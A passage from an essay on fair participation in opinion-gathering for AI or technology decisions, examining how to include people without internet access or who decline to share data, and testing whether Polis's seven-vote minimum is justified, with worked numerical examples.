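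People without internet access need a different remedy because they can judge for themselves. Lerman (2013), in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, warned that governments and companies may routinely ignore the needs of billions of people who produce little data. Appointing a trustee for a competent adult who has no broadband would be patronising. The developer should instead ask them by telephone, by post or in person.

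A person who declines to contribute data because they don't care has little reason to complain about losing influence over a matter of taste. But they still have interests, and ignoring every question about writing style doesn't mean they have agreed to receive dangerous medical advice.

People who refuse in order to protect their privacy may care a great deal about the result. They object to the loss of privacy, and a minimum increases that loss. A developer can count single votes without recording who cast them, as in a secret ballot. To check that someone has reached seven votes, the developer has to know which seven came from the same person. That record may reveal much more than any one vote, particularly on politics or religion.

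A careful prediction of someone's missing answers may be better than nothing if they couldn't answer. But if they refused to have their views recorded, a personal prediction creates the kind of record they were trying to avoid. The developer can still include them in a population estimate by giving more weight to similar people who agreed to answer, without storing a guess about any individual.

### Testing a seven-vote minimum

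Four questions help to decide whether a particular minimum is fair:

1. Does it make the result more accurate or more secure?
2. Could a less exclusive method do the same job?
3. Do people below the minimum want different things from people above it?
4. What happens to the people it leaves out?

Whether Polis's seven-vote minimum is justified depends on the part of the software. It makes the map of opinion groups more accurate by keeping people with very few votes from piling up in the middle. But seven votes reveal less about a person when there are more statements. Someone with seven votes has answered most of a ten-statement consultation, but in one with 197 statements, like Taiwan's on ride-sharing, the software still has to fill in 96 per cent of that person's votes. The minimum doesn't make a simple tally more accurate, because a vote on one statement makes sense on its own. It also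 offers little security, since a program can cast seven votes in seconds.

Even the groups could include people who cast fewer than seven votes. The software could draw the map using only people who meet that minimum, then estimate how likely each remaining person is to belong to each group and divide that person's votes accordingly. This could change which statements count as common ground. Suppose 20 of 25 voters in one group and 14 of 20 in the other agree with a statement, giving it a score of 0.56. Another 20 people below the minimum also voted on it, and eight of them agreed. If nothing is known about which group they belong to, the software can assign half of each vote to each group. Agreement then falls to 24 of 35 in one group and 18 of 30 in the other, and the score drops to 0.41.

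The people left out hold different views from the rest in some consultations but not in others. In the consultation where 60 of 109 participants fell below the minimum, those 60 could have cast at most 360 votes in total. Spread over 30 statements, that would be 12 votes per statement, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, too wide to show much about any one statement. But taken together, 360 votes would show how often the 60 sided with the majority of the other 49, to within five points or slightly more. If they sided with that majority much less often than a typical member of the 49 did, the organiser would know that the groups did not represent them.

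Those 60 people were left out of the groups, the tallies and the common-ground score. Being left out once, on a minor question, does little harm. The harm grows if the same people fall below the minimum every time, a problem that Bachmann and colleagues discuss as temporal fairness. If each of ten consultations left out a random 55 per cent of participants, only about one person in 400 would be left out of all ten. If the rule always excluded the people with the least free time, 55 per cent of participants would be left out of all ten.

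An organiser can therefore defend the seven-vote minimum for drawing the map, but only weakly for the common-ground score and not at all for the tallies. Polis could also tell people who stop after five votes that two more would place them in a group, which would help those who have another minute.
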